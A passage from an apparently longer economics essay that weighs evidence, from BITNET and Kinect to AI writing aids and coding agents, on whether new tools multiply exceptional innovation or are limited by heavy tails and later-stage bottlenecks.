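Counting only the work that clears a high bar can also exaggerate how much better one source of work is than another. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, by Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, compared people's ideas for new products for college students with ideas from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Judged by how willing people were to buy the products, the models' ideas were better on average and seven times as likely to rank in the top 10 percent. If the pool had equal numbers of both kinds, and the quality of each were normally distributed with the same spread, an average about one standard deviation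 higher would be enough to produce that sevenfold difference.

### More attempts

A tool that reduces the time or money each attempt takes lets people try more often, and for many kinds of innovation only the best attempt counts. For example, nobody needs the second-best vaccine design if the best one is available to everyone. How much the best attempt improves with more attempts depends almost entirely on the upper tail of the distribution of quality.

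Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a general rule. Let G(x) be the probability that a single attempt turns out better than x, and let Z be the best of N independent attempts. For the best to be no higher than x, all N attempts must be no higher than x, which has probability (1 − G(x))ᴺ. If x is the level at which G(x) = m/N, this becomes

(1 − m/N)ᴺ,

which approaches e^(−m) as N grows. So N × G(Z) settles into a fixed distribution with an average of 1, whatever the shape of the original distribution. In other words, after N attempts the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1 in N. Jones compares this to the weather. If the climate is stable and someone has recorded N days of temperatures, the chance that today is the hottest yet is about 1 in N.

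A typical value for the best of N attempts is the Z that solves N × G(Z) = 1. Under a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, G(x) = x^(−a), so Z = N^(1/a). With a = 1.5, the best of 1,000 attempts is typically around 100 and the best of 2,000 is around 159. The best varies a lot between sets of attempts, and in about four out of five sets of 1,000 it would fall between 57 and 450.

| Distribution of attempts | How the best grows with N | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
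|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 | Its lead over the mean grows roughly as √(log N) | 146 | 171 |
| Exponential, with a mean of 1 | log N | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Lognormal, with a median of 1 and σ = 1 | Exponential of a multiple of √(log N) | 22 | 116 |
| Pareto, with a minimum of 1 and a = 1.5 | N^(2/3) | 100 | 10,000 |

If people make a thousand times as many attempts, the best one is 100 times better under the Pareto distribution but only 17 percent better under the normal distribution. The lognormal falls between the two, and the model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to physicists behaves much like the lognormal.

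If quality has a thin tail, a tool that only doubles the number of attempts will hardly improve the best result. But Jones points out that new ideas often combine old ones. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2ᴺ possible recipes, so 20 ingredients give about a million and 40 give about a trillion. If researchers can evaluate all the recipes, the best recipe keeps improving steadily even under a thin-tailed distribution, as long as the number of ingredients grows exponentially.

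The difficulty is evaluating the combinations. Jones reports that the economist George Akerlof granted that their number was huge but asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" A tool that only proposes recipes will produce many bad ones. A tool that can also test them cheaply might allow the enormous increase in attempts that is needed when tails are thin.

Patent counts are some evidence of whether ideas have a Pareto tail or a thin one. With a Pareto tail, each record beats the last by a large proportion, so a steady flow of records can sustain exponential economic growth. With a thin tail, most records are only slightly better than the last, so the flow must increase over time to sustain that growth. Jones notes that annual US patents to domestic inventors stood at about 40,000 in 1915, 1950 and 1985, as expected with a Pareto tail, but reached 186,000 in 2019. A separate count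 of breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over a century.

Jones takes this as support for thin tails. But changes in patent law may explain part of the rise, and the count of breakthroughs grew unevenly, collapsing during the Second World War and staying fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. The question seems unsettled, and it concerns the quality of ideas rather than how much each person produces.

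### When nobody can predict the hits

New makers add attempts too, but only if they are as likely to succeed as existing makers, which depends on why they weren't making things before. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2016) presents the optimistic case for recorded music, comparing making new products to drawing from an urn. When the cost of recording and releasing a song falls, society can afford more draws, and if nobody can tell in advance which songs people will like, some of the additional draws will be hits.

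In the model, an investor backs a song if its expected revenue exceeds T, the cost of bringing it to market. Expected revenue is the song's true revenue plus an error. If the cost falls to T′, songs with expected revenue between T′ and T are also released. If the investor predicts revenue perfectly, the new songs' true revenue also falls in that range, so none of them earns more than the weakest song already on sale. If the predictions are unrelated to true revenue, the new songs earn as much on average as the old ones.

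The same applies to the invented population. Suppose three million people want to make things and their output would follow the same Pareto distribution, but investors can afford to back only a million of them. If investors have perfect foresight, they already back all 3,000 potential exceptional innovators, and backing the other two million people adds none. If they choose at random, they back only 1,000, and backing everyone adds 2,000.

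Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated where music falls between these extremes. They measured demand from digital song sales in 17 countries, then tried to predict how well songs released in the United States in 2011 would sell from information available beforehand, such as the artist's past sales, genre and record label. Their model explained about 32 percent of the variation in the songs' appeal. They then calculated how much worse off listeners would be without the least promising two thirds of that year's songs.

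Tripling the number of new songs gave listeners $10.09 million in value beyond what they paid. If investors could have predicted popularity perfectly, the added two thirds would have been the least popular songs, worth only $0.51 million. Unpredictability therefore made the same tripling about 20 times as valuable. If investors had known nothing about which songs would be popular, the added songs would have been worth $152 million, or 299 times as much as with perfect prediction.

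The ratio of 20 depends on how well investors can forecast. When Aguiar and Waldfogel gave their hypothetical investors slightly better information, enough to explain 43 percent of the variation, the ratio fell to 7.6. Record companies know things that aren't in sales data, such as how a demo sounds, so the true ratio could well be lower than 20. Still, the screenwriter William Goldman said of films that "nobody knows anything", which suggests that experts in these industries often fail to predict success.

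The $10 million gain is also small in dollars, about a seventh of 1 percent of the roughly $7 billion Americans spent on recorded music that year. Aguiar and Waldfogel put the benefit at only about $43 million even when they include the additional songs from every year since 2000. More than two million older songs remained on sale, so listeners who lost a new favourite would often have found another song they liked. In this model, costs also had to fall by a factor of about 100 for the number of new songs to triple, because expected revenue drops quickly as investors move on to less promising songs.

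These estimates assume that listeners find the good songs. Aguiar and Waldfogel leave out the time people spend searching, and they argue that online reviews and recommendations have kept up with the increase in releases. That might not hold for a much larger increase. Goldberg and Lam (2025) model markets where consumers have to search among creative goods and cheap AI-made work can cause congestion and crowd out other work. The book market has had such an increase. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that monthly releases tripled from 2022 to late 2025, that use of the average book fell, and that more books reached a modest level of use.

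### When the people left out were weaker

Aguiar and Waldfogel's result reverses if people know their own ability and stay out because they wouldn't do well. *Non-linear Effects of Taxation on Growth* (Jaimovich and Rebelo, 2012) models an economy where entrepreneurial ability follows a Pareto distribution and everyone chooses between a wage and the profits from their own inventions. The least able person who chooses to invent is much less productive than the average inventor. A moderate tax on profits drives out only the least able inventors, so growth hardly changes. Growth stalls only when taxes are high enough to drive out the best inventors too.

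Bell and colleagues use a similar model with a set at 1.26, which they estimated from inventors' incomes, so output is even more concentrated than in the hypothetical population. In their model, a 40 percent tax on inventors' earnings reduces the number of inventors by 48 percent but quality-weighted innovation by only 12.5 percent. Removing the tax would nearly double the number of inventors but raise innovation by only about 14 percent. If a tool works like a tax cut, by making invention slightly more rewarding, many of the newcomers may add very little.

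The same model gives a very different answer for people who never considered inventing because they hadn't met any inventors. Doubling the share of people with this exposure doubles both the number of inventors and total innovation. This result depends heavily on Bell and colleagues' assumption that people who never considered inventing are as able, on average, as those who did. They base the assumption on evidence such as early childhood mathematics scores, which they interpret as showing that women, members of minorities and people from low-income families have about the same ability to innovate as everyone else. For family income that is only roughly true, since third-grade scores explained nearly a third of the gap in invention between richer and poorer New York pupils. Citations to these groups' patents support the separate claim that a lack of exposure kept people out, rather than a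 high barrier to entry that stopped only the weaker candidates.

Unpredictability complicates the comparison with taxes. When Bell and colleagues assumed that luck caused 90 percent of the inequality in earnings, a 40 percent tax reduced innovation by 70.5 percent if people cared only about their average earnings, but by 9.4 percent if they disliked risk. Making a rare fortune slightly larger does little to attract a person who dislikes risk. But a tax takes most from people who succeed, while a cheaper way to make a prototype also saves money for people who fail. This makes trying less risky, so it might attract more newcomers than the tax results suggest.

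### What the argument from rarity has to assume

A tool will leave the innovation rate almost unchanged only if it does little for the few people who produce the most and little for everyone else combined. Sceptics usually argue only that it will do little for everyone else. Cuban, for instance, expects AI to make creators far more creative. If creators are the top 1 percent and a = 1.5, doubling their output raises the total by more than a fifth. To argue that innovation will barely speed up, a sceptic also needs a reason to think the top producers will gain little, such as that they are already close to the limit of what anyone can do or that some other stage of their work holds them back.

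Sceptics have a stronger case when they say that few additional people will become exceptional. This claim is true if the tool adds a fixed amount to heavy-tailed output, if it helps only the weakest, or if it multiplies the output only of people who are too far below the threshold for exceptional work to reach it. The claim is false if the tool multiplies the output of people just below that threshold. Sceptics who say that the tool works best for people who are already good have conceded that it does this.

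The argument also depends on why people stayed out before the tool arrived. Newcomers will add few outstanding works if they had stayed out because they, or investors and employers, correctly judged that they had less ability. But if they stayed out because nobody had shown them that innovating was possible for them, or because nobody could have predicted their success, the rarity of exceptional innovators today is little reason to expect narrow gains. Under a thin-tailed distribution, even newcomers as able as existing innovators would hardly improve the single best work, though they would still add to the number of good ones.

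## Which people gain most from a new tool

In studies of how much people produce, new tools have more often helped people in the middle or near the bottom than those at the top. The argument from rarity depends on the opposite pattern. If a new tool works mainly through people who are already exceptional, we would expect it to be amplifying, meaning that stronger performers gain a larger percentage than weaker ones. Fewer studies have measured quality, and the findings on output may not hold there.

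### Computer networks in universities

BITNET was an early computer network that let academics exchange email and data files. The City University of New York and Yale joined first, in May 1981, and other universities followed at different times during the decade. Researchers could therefore compare universities that had joined with those that hadn't yet.

In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) followed 270 US universities that published in seven leading electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. For each pair of universities, they checked whether researchers from both had written a paper together in each year. In a typical year, only about one pair in 750 had. The rate rose by about 40 percent after both universities in a pair had joined BITNET. It did not rise when only one had joined, or in the years before both had, which makes it less likely that the increase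 came from ambitious universities improving in every way at once.

Agrawal and Goldfarb also ranked the universities by their grants from the National Science Foundation and divided them into three tiers of 90. Collaboration between top-tier and middle-tier universities rose by 133 percent, while collaboration among top-tier universities showed no clear change. Total publications rose only in the middle tier. One possible reason is that researchers at top universities ran the lasers and robots and sent the data to colleagues elsewhere for analysis. The effect was several times larger when the two universities were near each other, as MIT and Northeastern are, so email seems to have helped most when people could also meet.

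BITNET therefore wasn't a levelling tool in the strict sense, because the lowest tier gained nothing measurable.

The middle tier's gain may also overstate how much new research BITNET produced. The seven journals published no more papers at the end of the decade than at the start, and Agrawal and Goldfarb credited a joint paper to every university on it. If MIT researchers wrote a paper with Northeastern colleagues that they would otherwise have written alone, Northeastern's count rose by one, but the total number of papers didn't change. Agrawal and Goldfarb acknowledge that their data can't show whether BITNET raised productivity overall.

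Patents are better evidence that BITNET led to new work. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* finds that after the network arrived, patenting rose substantially among inventors with university connections, mostly in new teams, but not among company inventors without such connections.

*The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2009) studied individual scientists instead of universities. It followed 3,771 life scientists at 430 US institutions over 25 years and recorded when each institution joined BITNET. It measured the quality of each scientist's papers by the average impact factor of the journals that published them, which reflects how often other researchers cite a typical article in those journals.

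| Rank of the scientist's university | Papers per year after BITNET | Average impact factor after BITNET |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | No clear change | 11% higher |
| 26 to 50 | 17% more | No clear change |
| Below 50 | 6% more | No clear change |

After their universities joined BITNET, scientists at mid-ranked universities published more papers in journals of about the same standing, while those at the top universities published about as many papers but in better journals. BITNET therefore appears to have narrowed the gap between elite universities and the rest in number of papers but widened it in journal quality. The estimates for the top 25 universities may be less reliable than the others, because nearly all of them joined within five years, which soon left few unconnected scientists at similarly ranked universities for comparison.

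The gains also varied by career stage and gender. Scientists who had earned their doctorates 9 to 14 years earlier published about 16 percent more papers. Those in their first four years did not publish more, but their papers appeared in journals with an 11 percent higher impact factor. Women's output rose by 13 percent, significantly more than men's, but women's papers did not appear in better journals.

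Ding and her co-authors call information technology "an equalizing force" in the abstract of the published version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*. They base this on the number of papers and new co-authors, and do not mention journal quality there.

### A games accessory in the laboratory

Microsoft launched Kinect, a motion-sensing add-on for its Xbox 360 games console, in November 2010. Hackers soon released free software that let other devices use it. Until then, researchers who wanted to track movement in three dimensions had to write complex algorithms to interpret camera images. Kinect did much of that work for them. Its arrival is a useful natural experiment because Microsoft had designed it for games and the hack was unexpected, so researchers could hardly have planned their projects around it.

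*Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (Teodoridis, 2018) found that cheap motion sensing reduced the need for motion-sensing specialists on research teams. It also helped specialists in other areas take part, usually by working with generalists.

In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) followed individual computer scientists and electrical engineers. After Kinect arrived, researchers published more and worked on more varied topics, whether or not they had studied motion sensing before. The effect was stronger among newcomers to motion sensing. One of them, who had studied sound waves, began developing ways to detect seizures in infants from audio and video. But among those who already worked on motion sensing, the most specialised benefited most.

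Kinect helped people who were weak at motion sensing, but they were not necessarily weak researchers. A leading expert on sound who had never worked with motion would count as a newcomer in this study. A tool that supplies one skill can narrow the gap in that skill and still widen the gap between researchers' careers, if the people who use it best are strong in other ways.

Other tools have done less to bring fields together. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. In *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared 692 structural biologists who used AlphaFold with 2,822 who didn't. They found that using it increased collaboration with computer scientists by only 0.48 percent, and they suggest that many biologists didn't need an expert partner because the tool had become easy to use.

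### Customer support and small businesses

Early experiments with AI in ordinary jobs also gave conflicting answers. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that among customer-support workers with an AI assistant, the less experienced gained the most, and international workers wrote more fluent English (summarised in Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2026, *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*). When Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave entrepreneurs in Kenya an AI adviser, strong firms gained while weak ones lost.

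The difference between the tasks may explain this. Many customers have the same problems, so a new worker can do well by passing on an answer that has worked before. An entrepreneur who asks an AI how to increase sales may get ten suggestions that sound sensible, of which two suit the business and one would ruin it. The entrepreneur still needs the judgment to choose between them. If this explanation is right, a tool narrows the gap between strong and weak performers when it replaces the skill that separates them, and widens the gap when people still need that skill to use the tool well.

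Both experiments used systems much weaker than today's. A better adviser might discard the ruinous suggestion itself, which would help weak entrepreneurs most.

### Feedback on 31,020 manuscripts

Research depends heavily on judgment, so AI might help the strongest researchers most. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea with a randomised experiment. The experiment used papers posted between January and June 2024 on arXiv, where researchers share papers before journals review them. Authors in the treatment group received an email with a link to an AI-written review of their paper, suggestions for other titles and a grammar check. The control group received nothing.

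Nearly 10 percent of the papers had a new version by the time the feedback was ready. Wang and colleagues excluded these, leaving 31,020 papers in 150 fields, about half in each group. They then counted how many revised versions the authors posted in the next month.

Authors who received feedback posted 0.044 revisions per paper, compared with 0.039 for those who didn't. This 12.55 percent increase was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. It amounts to about one extra revision for every 200 papers that received feedback, so the whole experiment produced only about 75 extra revisions.

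The effect on people who read the feedback was probably larger, since the treatment group includes people who ignored the email. But the email might also have reminded some authors to finish a revision, regardless of the feedback. Wang and colleagues doubt that reminders explain the whole effect, partly because the feedback seems to have changed how people wrote later. Among authors who had previously used little or no AI in their writing, the estimated share of AI-written text in abstracts over the following year was 15.0 percent in the treatment group and 14.2 percent in the control group.

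The gains appeared to go mainly to less established authors. Revisions rose by 18.9 percent among authors earlier in their careers and by 20.2 percent among those with a lower h-index. They rose by 19.9 percent for papers whose contacted authors all worked outside English-speaking countries, and by 26.4 percent for papers that cited fewer sources. The effect on the opposite group in each comparison was small and not statistically significant.

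Wang and colleagues conclude that AI could be an equaliser in science. However, in their main results, they test whether the effect in each group differs from zero, not whether the effects differ between groups. An effect of the same true size can be significant in one group and not in another because chance can raise one estimate and lower the other.

By a rough calculation, with about 0.04 revisions per paper and half of the papers in each group, the standard error of each group's effect (how far it would typically vary by chance) is about 0.0033, and that of the difference between two groups is about 0.0046. The effect was an extra 0.007 revisions per paper outside English-speaking countries and close to zero within them. That difference is about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in eight. The differences by career stage and h-index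 appear to be smaller.

The four comparisons point the same way, but they are not independent. Early-career authors usually have a low h-index, for example, so those two comparisons largely cover the same people. The experiment provides good evidence that AI feedback prompts a few more revisions, but only weak evidence that less established authors respond more.

The design also removed one of the main ways a tool might favour strong researchers. Wang and colleagues gave everyone in the treatment group the same kind of feedback, so nobody had to decide what to ask or how to ask it. They did this to separate the effect of the feedback from people's skill at prompting. In ordinary use that skill matters, and it may be greater among researchers who already know what is wrong with their papers.

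An extra revision doesn't necessarily make a paper better. Wang and colleagues compared old and new versions and found slightly more substantive changes in the treatment group, on matters such as ethics and novelty, but they describe this analysis as exploratory. The feedback came from early 2024 models. Today's models might find errors that an expert would miss, which would give established authors more reason to read the email.

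### Who writes with AI

Many researchers now use AI to write, and their word choice often reveals it. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in more than two million biomedical papers published from 2021 to 2024. It rose from 3.8 to 19.3 percent in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 5.7 to 17.1 percent in those from English-speaking countries. The starting figures must be mostly false positives, because those papers predate ChatGPT, so the increases are more informative than the levels.

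Among corresponding authors, who usually oversee a paper, the increase was larger for people with fewer publications, fewer citations or shorter careers, and for people at lower-ranked institutions. But among first authors in non-English-speaking countries, who usually write the first draft, established and less established researchers increased their use by nearly the same amount. Apparently, when researchers have to draft a paper in a second language, help with English is nearly as useful to those with many publications as to those with few.

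Researchers who had published on AI before 2023 also took up AI writing more than others, especially in non-English-speaking countries. So the fastest adopters included both people who needed it most and people who already understood it.

Adopting a tool doesn't necessarily mean gaining much from it. Liu and colleagues found only a modest link between greater use of AI and publishing more papers. Filimonovic and colleagues found a much stronger link in economics, psychology and the other social sciences. They classified researchers as AI-assisted writers if words typical of AI-written text became more common in their titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release, and matched them with similar researchers who showed no such change. The sample contained 107,418 people. The AI-assisted writers published 19 percent more peer-reviewed articles than the matched group in 2023, 42 percent more in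 2024 and 72 percent more in 2025. Under other definitions of an AI-assisted writer, the 2025 figure ranged from 52 to 88 percent.

Early-career researchers gained more than senior ones, and people in countries whose languages are very different from English gained more than those in countries with closer languages. Filimonovic and colleagues had predicted both results, reasoning that these groups find academic writing in English hardest. They had also noted that senior researchers might gain more, because they usually have more unfinished projects that could benefit from faster writing. Women and men gained about equally.

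The 72 percent figure probably overstates how much AI helps a typical researcher. Researchers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and those about to have a productive few years may have been more likely to try it. The method of identifying AI-assisted writers could also inflate the figure. Only people who published after 2022 could show the telltale words, so the comparison group would include people who had stopped publishing unless it was limited to those who continued. Career stage is also hard to interpret, as Filimonovic and colleagues point out, because younger researchers may be quicker to take up new tools.

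### Institutions with middling AI expertise

Researchers can also use AI as a method, for instance to classify images or analyse large sets of text. Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, looked for signs of this in 12.8 million papers outside computer science. They counted each paper's references to AI research and compared that count with the citations the paper received within five years. They also divided the papers into four equal groups by how highly the first author's institution ranked in AI research.

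In every group of institutions, papers that relied more on AI research received more citations, but the percentage gain was largest at institutions with middling AI expertise. Tan and colleagues argue that these institutions know enough about AI to use it well and are still close to the problems of other fields. Papers from the leading AI institutions drew more of their citations from AI researchers, while papers from the third group were cited across the widest range of fields.

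The estimates have two parts, one for whether a paper cites any AI research and one for how much it cites. The last column below combines them for a paper in which a tenth of the references are to AI research.

| AI expertise of the first author's institution | Gain from citing any AI research | Gain from each 10 percentage points of AI references | Combined gain with 10% AI references |
|---|---|---|---|
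| Lowest | 0.3% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| Second | 2.2% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| Third | 4.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| Highest | 4.8% | 5.1% | 10.2% |

The middle groups lead only in the second part. For a paper with 10 percent AI references, the combined gain rises steadily with expertise. The second group overtakes the highest only when AI research makes up more than about 15 percent of the references, and in most papers that cite AI research, the share is much smaller.

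The middle groups' lead in the second part is also statistically weak. Tan and colleagues tested it on several versions of the sample, and chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 6 to 17 percent of the time, depending on the version. The sample includes only institutions that appeared in an international ranking of AI research for at least eight years, so even the lowest group is far from the bottom of world science.

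Tan and colleagues report the same split by career stage, with early-career researchers gaining more from relying heavily on AI research and senior researchers gaining more from citing any at all. For a paper with 10 percent AI references, their figures imply 3.2 percent more citations if the first author is within five years of their first publication, and 6.1 percent more if they have been publishing for more than 17 years. Senior researchers may get more out of AI, or readers may pay more attention when a well-known researcher takes up a fashionable method. Citing AI research is only a rough sign that someone used AI.

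### The materials study that MIT disowned

For six months, the best-known evidence on who gains from AI in research was *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT economics doctoral student, posted on arXiv in November 2024. It described a US company with more than 1,000 researchers that had introduced an AI tool for discovering materials. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* (2025), the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44 percent more new materials, filed 39 percent more patents and generated 17 percent more product innovations. The paper also reported that the top scientists gained far more than the rest.

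On May 16, 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that, after a confidential review, it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper. It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn and said the author was no longer at MIT. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who were thanked in a footnote to the paper, had raised concerns about it and said that nobody should rely on its findings. They went public because the paper was already influencing discussions and projections of AI's effects on science.

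When this paper was discredited, the argument from rarity lost more support than most theories did. The study seemed to have measured discoveries and patents in a working laboratory, rather than drafts and revisions, and to have compared strong scientists with weak ones. Its results closely matched the premise that a tool works mainly through people who are already exceptional. None of the other studies of AI in research described here combines these features.

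Optimists can no longer cite the paper's 44 percent increase in discoveries. The paper's three headline figures also seemed to show gains shrinking between discovery and product, as would happen if later stages were bottlenecks that limit the final result however much the other stages speed up. The paper can't be used as evidence of bottlenecks either.

Top scientists may well gain most from AI tools for discovering materials, and MIT's statement doesn't show otherwise, but this paper is no longer evidence that they do. Forecasts and reviews written before May 2025 may still rely on the paper, sometimes indirectly, so their claims about AI and scientific discovery need checking.

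### More papers and better papers

A tool can greatly increase the output of ordinary researchers and still produce few exceptional ones. This happened in the earlier example of a million makers, when everyone's output rose by the same amount. So evidence that a tool narrows the gap in how many papers or revisions people produce doesn't show who will do the best work with it.

When a tool saves time, researchers can finish more projects or put more work into the ones they have. Filimonovic and colleagues present these as two extremes, and the BITNET results seem to include an example of each. Scientists at mid-ranked universities may have used the network mainly to finish more papers, while those at top universities may have used it to improve papers they would have written anyway. This is speculative, because Ding and her co-authors did not observe how the scientists spent their time.

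*Communication costs in science* (2024) found a similar pattern with NSFNET, a later network that the National Science Foundation set up to connect universities. After an institution joined, citations per paper, a measure of quality, rose by more than 10 percent, mostly because of gains at middle-tier and top-tier institutions.

AI-assisted writing has had much less effect on where people publish than on how much. Filimonovic and colleagues found that the average standing of the journals AI-assisted writers published in improved by only about 1 percent in 2025. The writers' best placement each year improved by 5 percent, and their worst declined by 3 percent. Some of this would happen by chance, since people who publish more papers are likely to have a wider range of placements. When they compared people with the same number of papers, the decline in the worst placement largely disappeared,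 but the improvement in the best remained.

AI-assisted writers' best papers seem to have done slightly better, but the effects on journal standing were much less consistent between groups than the effects on output. Early-career researchers clearly increased their output more than their seniors did, but it is much less clear that they gained better papers. Leading journals also have limited space, so some of the improvement could have come at the expense of people who didn't use AI.

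A better test of exceptional work is to count papers that pass a high bar. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) did this for more than a million publications from 2004 to 2024, using several measures that combined novelty with later citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth, which is a large difference because only about 10 percent of all papers rank that high. However, the same pattern would appear if stronger teams were more likely to use AI. The top tenth is also a much lower bar than 1,000 citations.

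Researchers who applied existing AI models to their own problems did best at combining existing knowledge in unusual ways, while those who modified the models were more likely to introduce new concepts, which Ding, Lawson and Shapira identified by looking for new phrases. Modifying a model usually takes more skill than using one, so fewer people may be able to use AI in the most original ways, at least until AI systems can make the modifications themselves.

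## Whether more output brings more outstanding work

When a tool makes something cheaper to produce, people usually produce more of it, but the number of outstanding works doesn't necessarily rise. The additional works may be weak, or a later stage of production may limit how many good ones are completed. Average quality doesn't show whether the number of outstanding works has risen. If a field goes from 1,000 works with 10 outstanding ones to 3,000 works with 20, average quality has probably fallen, but the number of outstanding works has doubled.

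### Music and books before AI

Recorded music is an encouraging precedent. After digital technology made songs cheaper to record and sell, the number of new songs tripled. Aguiar and Waldfogel's estimates imply that some of the songs that had looked least promising became popular.

Books went through a similar change when Amazon's Kindle platform let authors sell e-books without a publisher. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (revised May 2026), Reimers and Waldfogel note that many self-published books became bestsellers.

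In both cases, the new technology made it cheaper to release work, but people still wrote the songs and books. AI can also change how the work is written. Reimers and Waldfogel point out that it might give writing ability to people who lack it, and might either help skilled writers or replace their skill. Success with digital music is therefore only weak evidence that AI-assisted work will include as many hits.

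### From code to released software

Software offers the most detailed evidence, because GitHub, a website where developers store and share projects, records each stage of the work. A developer writes lines of code in files and saves a set of related changes as a commit. The developer can then open a pull request to ask other people to review the changes and merge them into the project. Eventually the developer may package the project as a release, a numbered version for people to use.

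Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how three generations of AI tools affected each stage for more than 100,000 developers. Autocomplete, which became widely available in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and return a pull request.

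Nobody assigned these tools at random, so the results depend on the comparison group. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who had made a pull request on the same date a year earlier. People tend to try new tools when they are busy, so a comparison with idle developers would have exaggerated the gains. Developers from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would have hidden some of the gains.

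The table shows how much activity had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, compared with the matched developers.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
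| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues put the combined effect of three kinds of AI tool at 180 percent more commits, 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. These totals are rough because they add up effects on different groups of developers, and no single group went from using no AI to using all three. There is no figure for the effect of autonomous agents on releases because agents can't publish releases themselves.

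Some of the increase might have happened anyway, if people started using AI when their projects were getting busier. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, were more active at first, but the increase faded. People who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, were still making 23 percent more commits after 21 to 30 weeks. Even if busy periods explain all of that increase, it is far below the 109 percent for supervised agents.

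The figures for releases are less certain than those for commits. A percentage increase can't be calculated from zero, so Demirer and colleagues had to leave out anyone who had published no release in the weeks before adoption. That removed most of the sample, leaving only 2,800 of the 17,346 people who adopted Claude Code. Their releases rose by 29 percent, while the estimates for two other supervised tools, from GitHub and OpenAI, were close to zero.

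A count of releases also leaves out what each release contains. A developer who still publishes once a month, but includes twice as many improvements each time, appears to have gained nothing by this measure.

The study can't show whether AI leads new people to start making software, because everyone in it had already written code. Demirer and colleagues also excluded "vibe coding" products such as Replit and Lovable, which mainly serve people who aren't developers.

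### Weak links

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which every stage needs both human effort and material from the previous stage. When AI speeds up only the early stages, the later ones become bottlenecks.

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much more developers can produce. Suppose that writing code takes 40 percent of the time needed to make a product, and AI makes the coding instantaneous. If developers can't skip or speed up the other 60 percent, they can finish at most 67 percent more products in the same time (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67). Jones has derived a limit of the same form for the whole economy.

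The gains are smaller still if people can't move the time they save to the later stages. How much smaller depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the material that arrives from an earlier stage and the human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for time spent reviewing it. If human effort became 1 percent more expensive relative to that material, producers would shift the ratio between the two by only a quarter of 1 percent.

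In the model, if the output of one stage rises by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1 percent more material. Demirer and colleagues found that θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 best fitted the results for autocomplete, the only tool that directly affects just the writing of code. With those values, ρ is −3 and the factor becomes

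(0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 percent, so A starts at 3.28. Applying the formula once for each later stage gives the predictions below.

| Stage | Observed increase with autocomplete | Predicted increase |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10 percent. Tripling the code would provide nearly all of that gain, and a better autocomplete would add almost nothing.

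Supervised agents raised releases by 20 percent, twice as much as this limit allows. That suggests they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. A small improvement near the end of the process can therefore do more for the final result than a large one at the start.

Demirer and colleagues call their model of how people make software "highly stylized" and present the elasticity as suggestive. They fitted two values to five results, assumed the same values at every stage, and held human effort at the later stages fixed, although real developers can spend less time writing and more time reviewing.

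A sceptic who argues that AI will do little even for the best people still needs to identify a bottleneck. Early evidence suggests that such bottlenecks exist but shift as tools change. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by more than twice as much as commits, because they create pull requests directly. Among people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, the gain in commits rose sharply once Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The 30 percent increase in releases was measured with tools that people adopted in 2025 or earlier, and better tools may remove more of the obstacles later in the process.

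### More apps and the same amount of use

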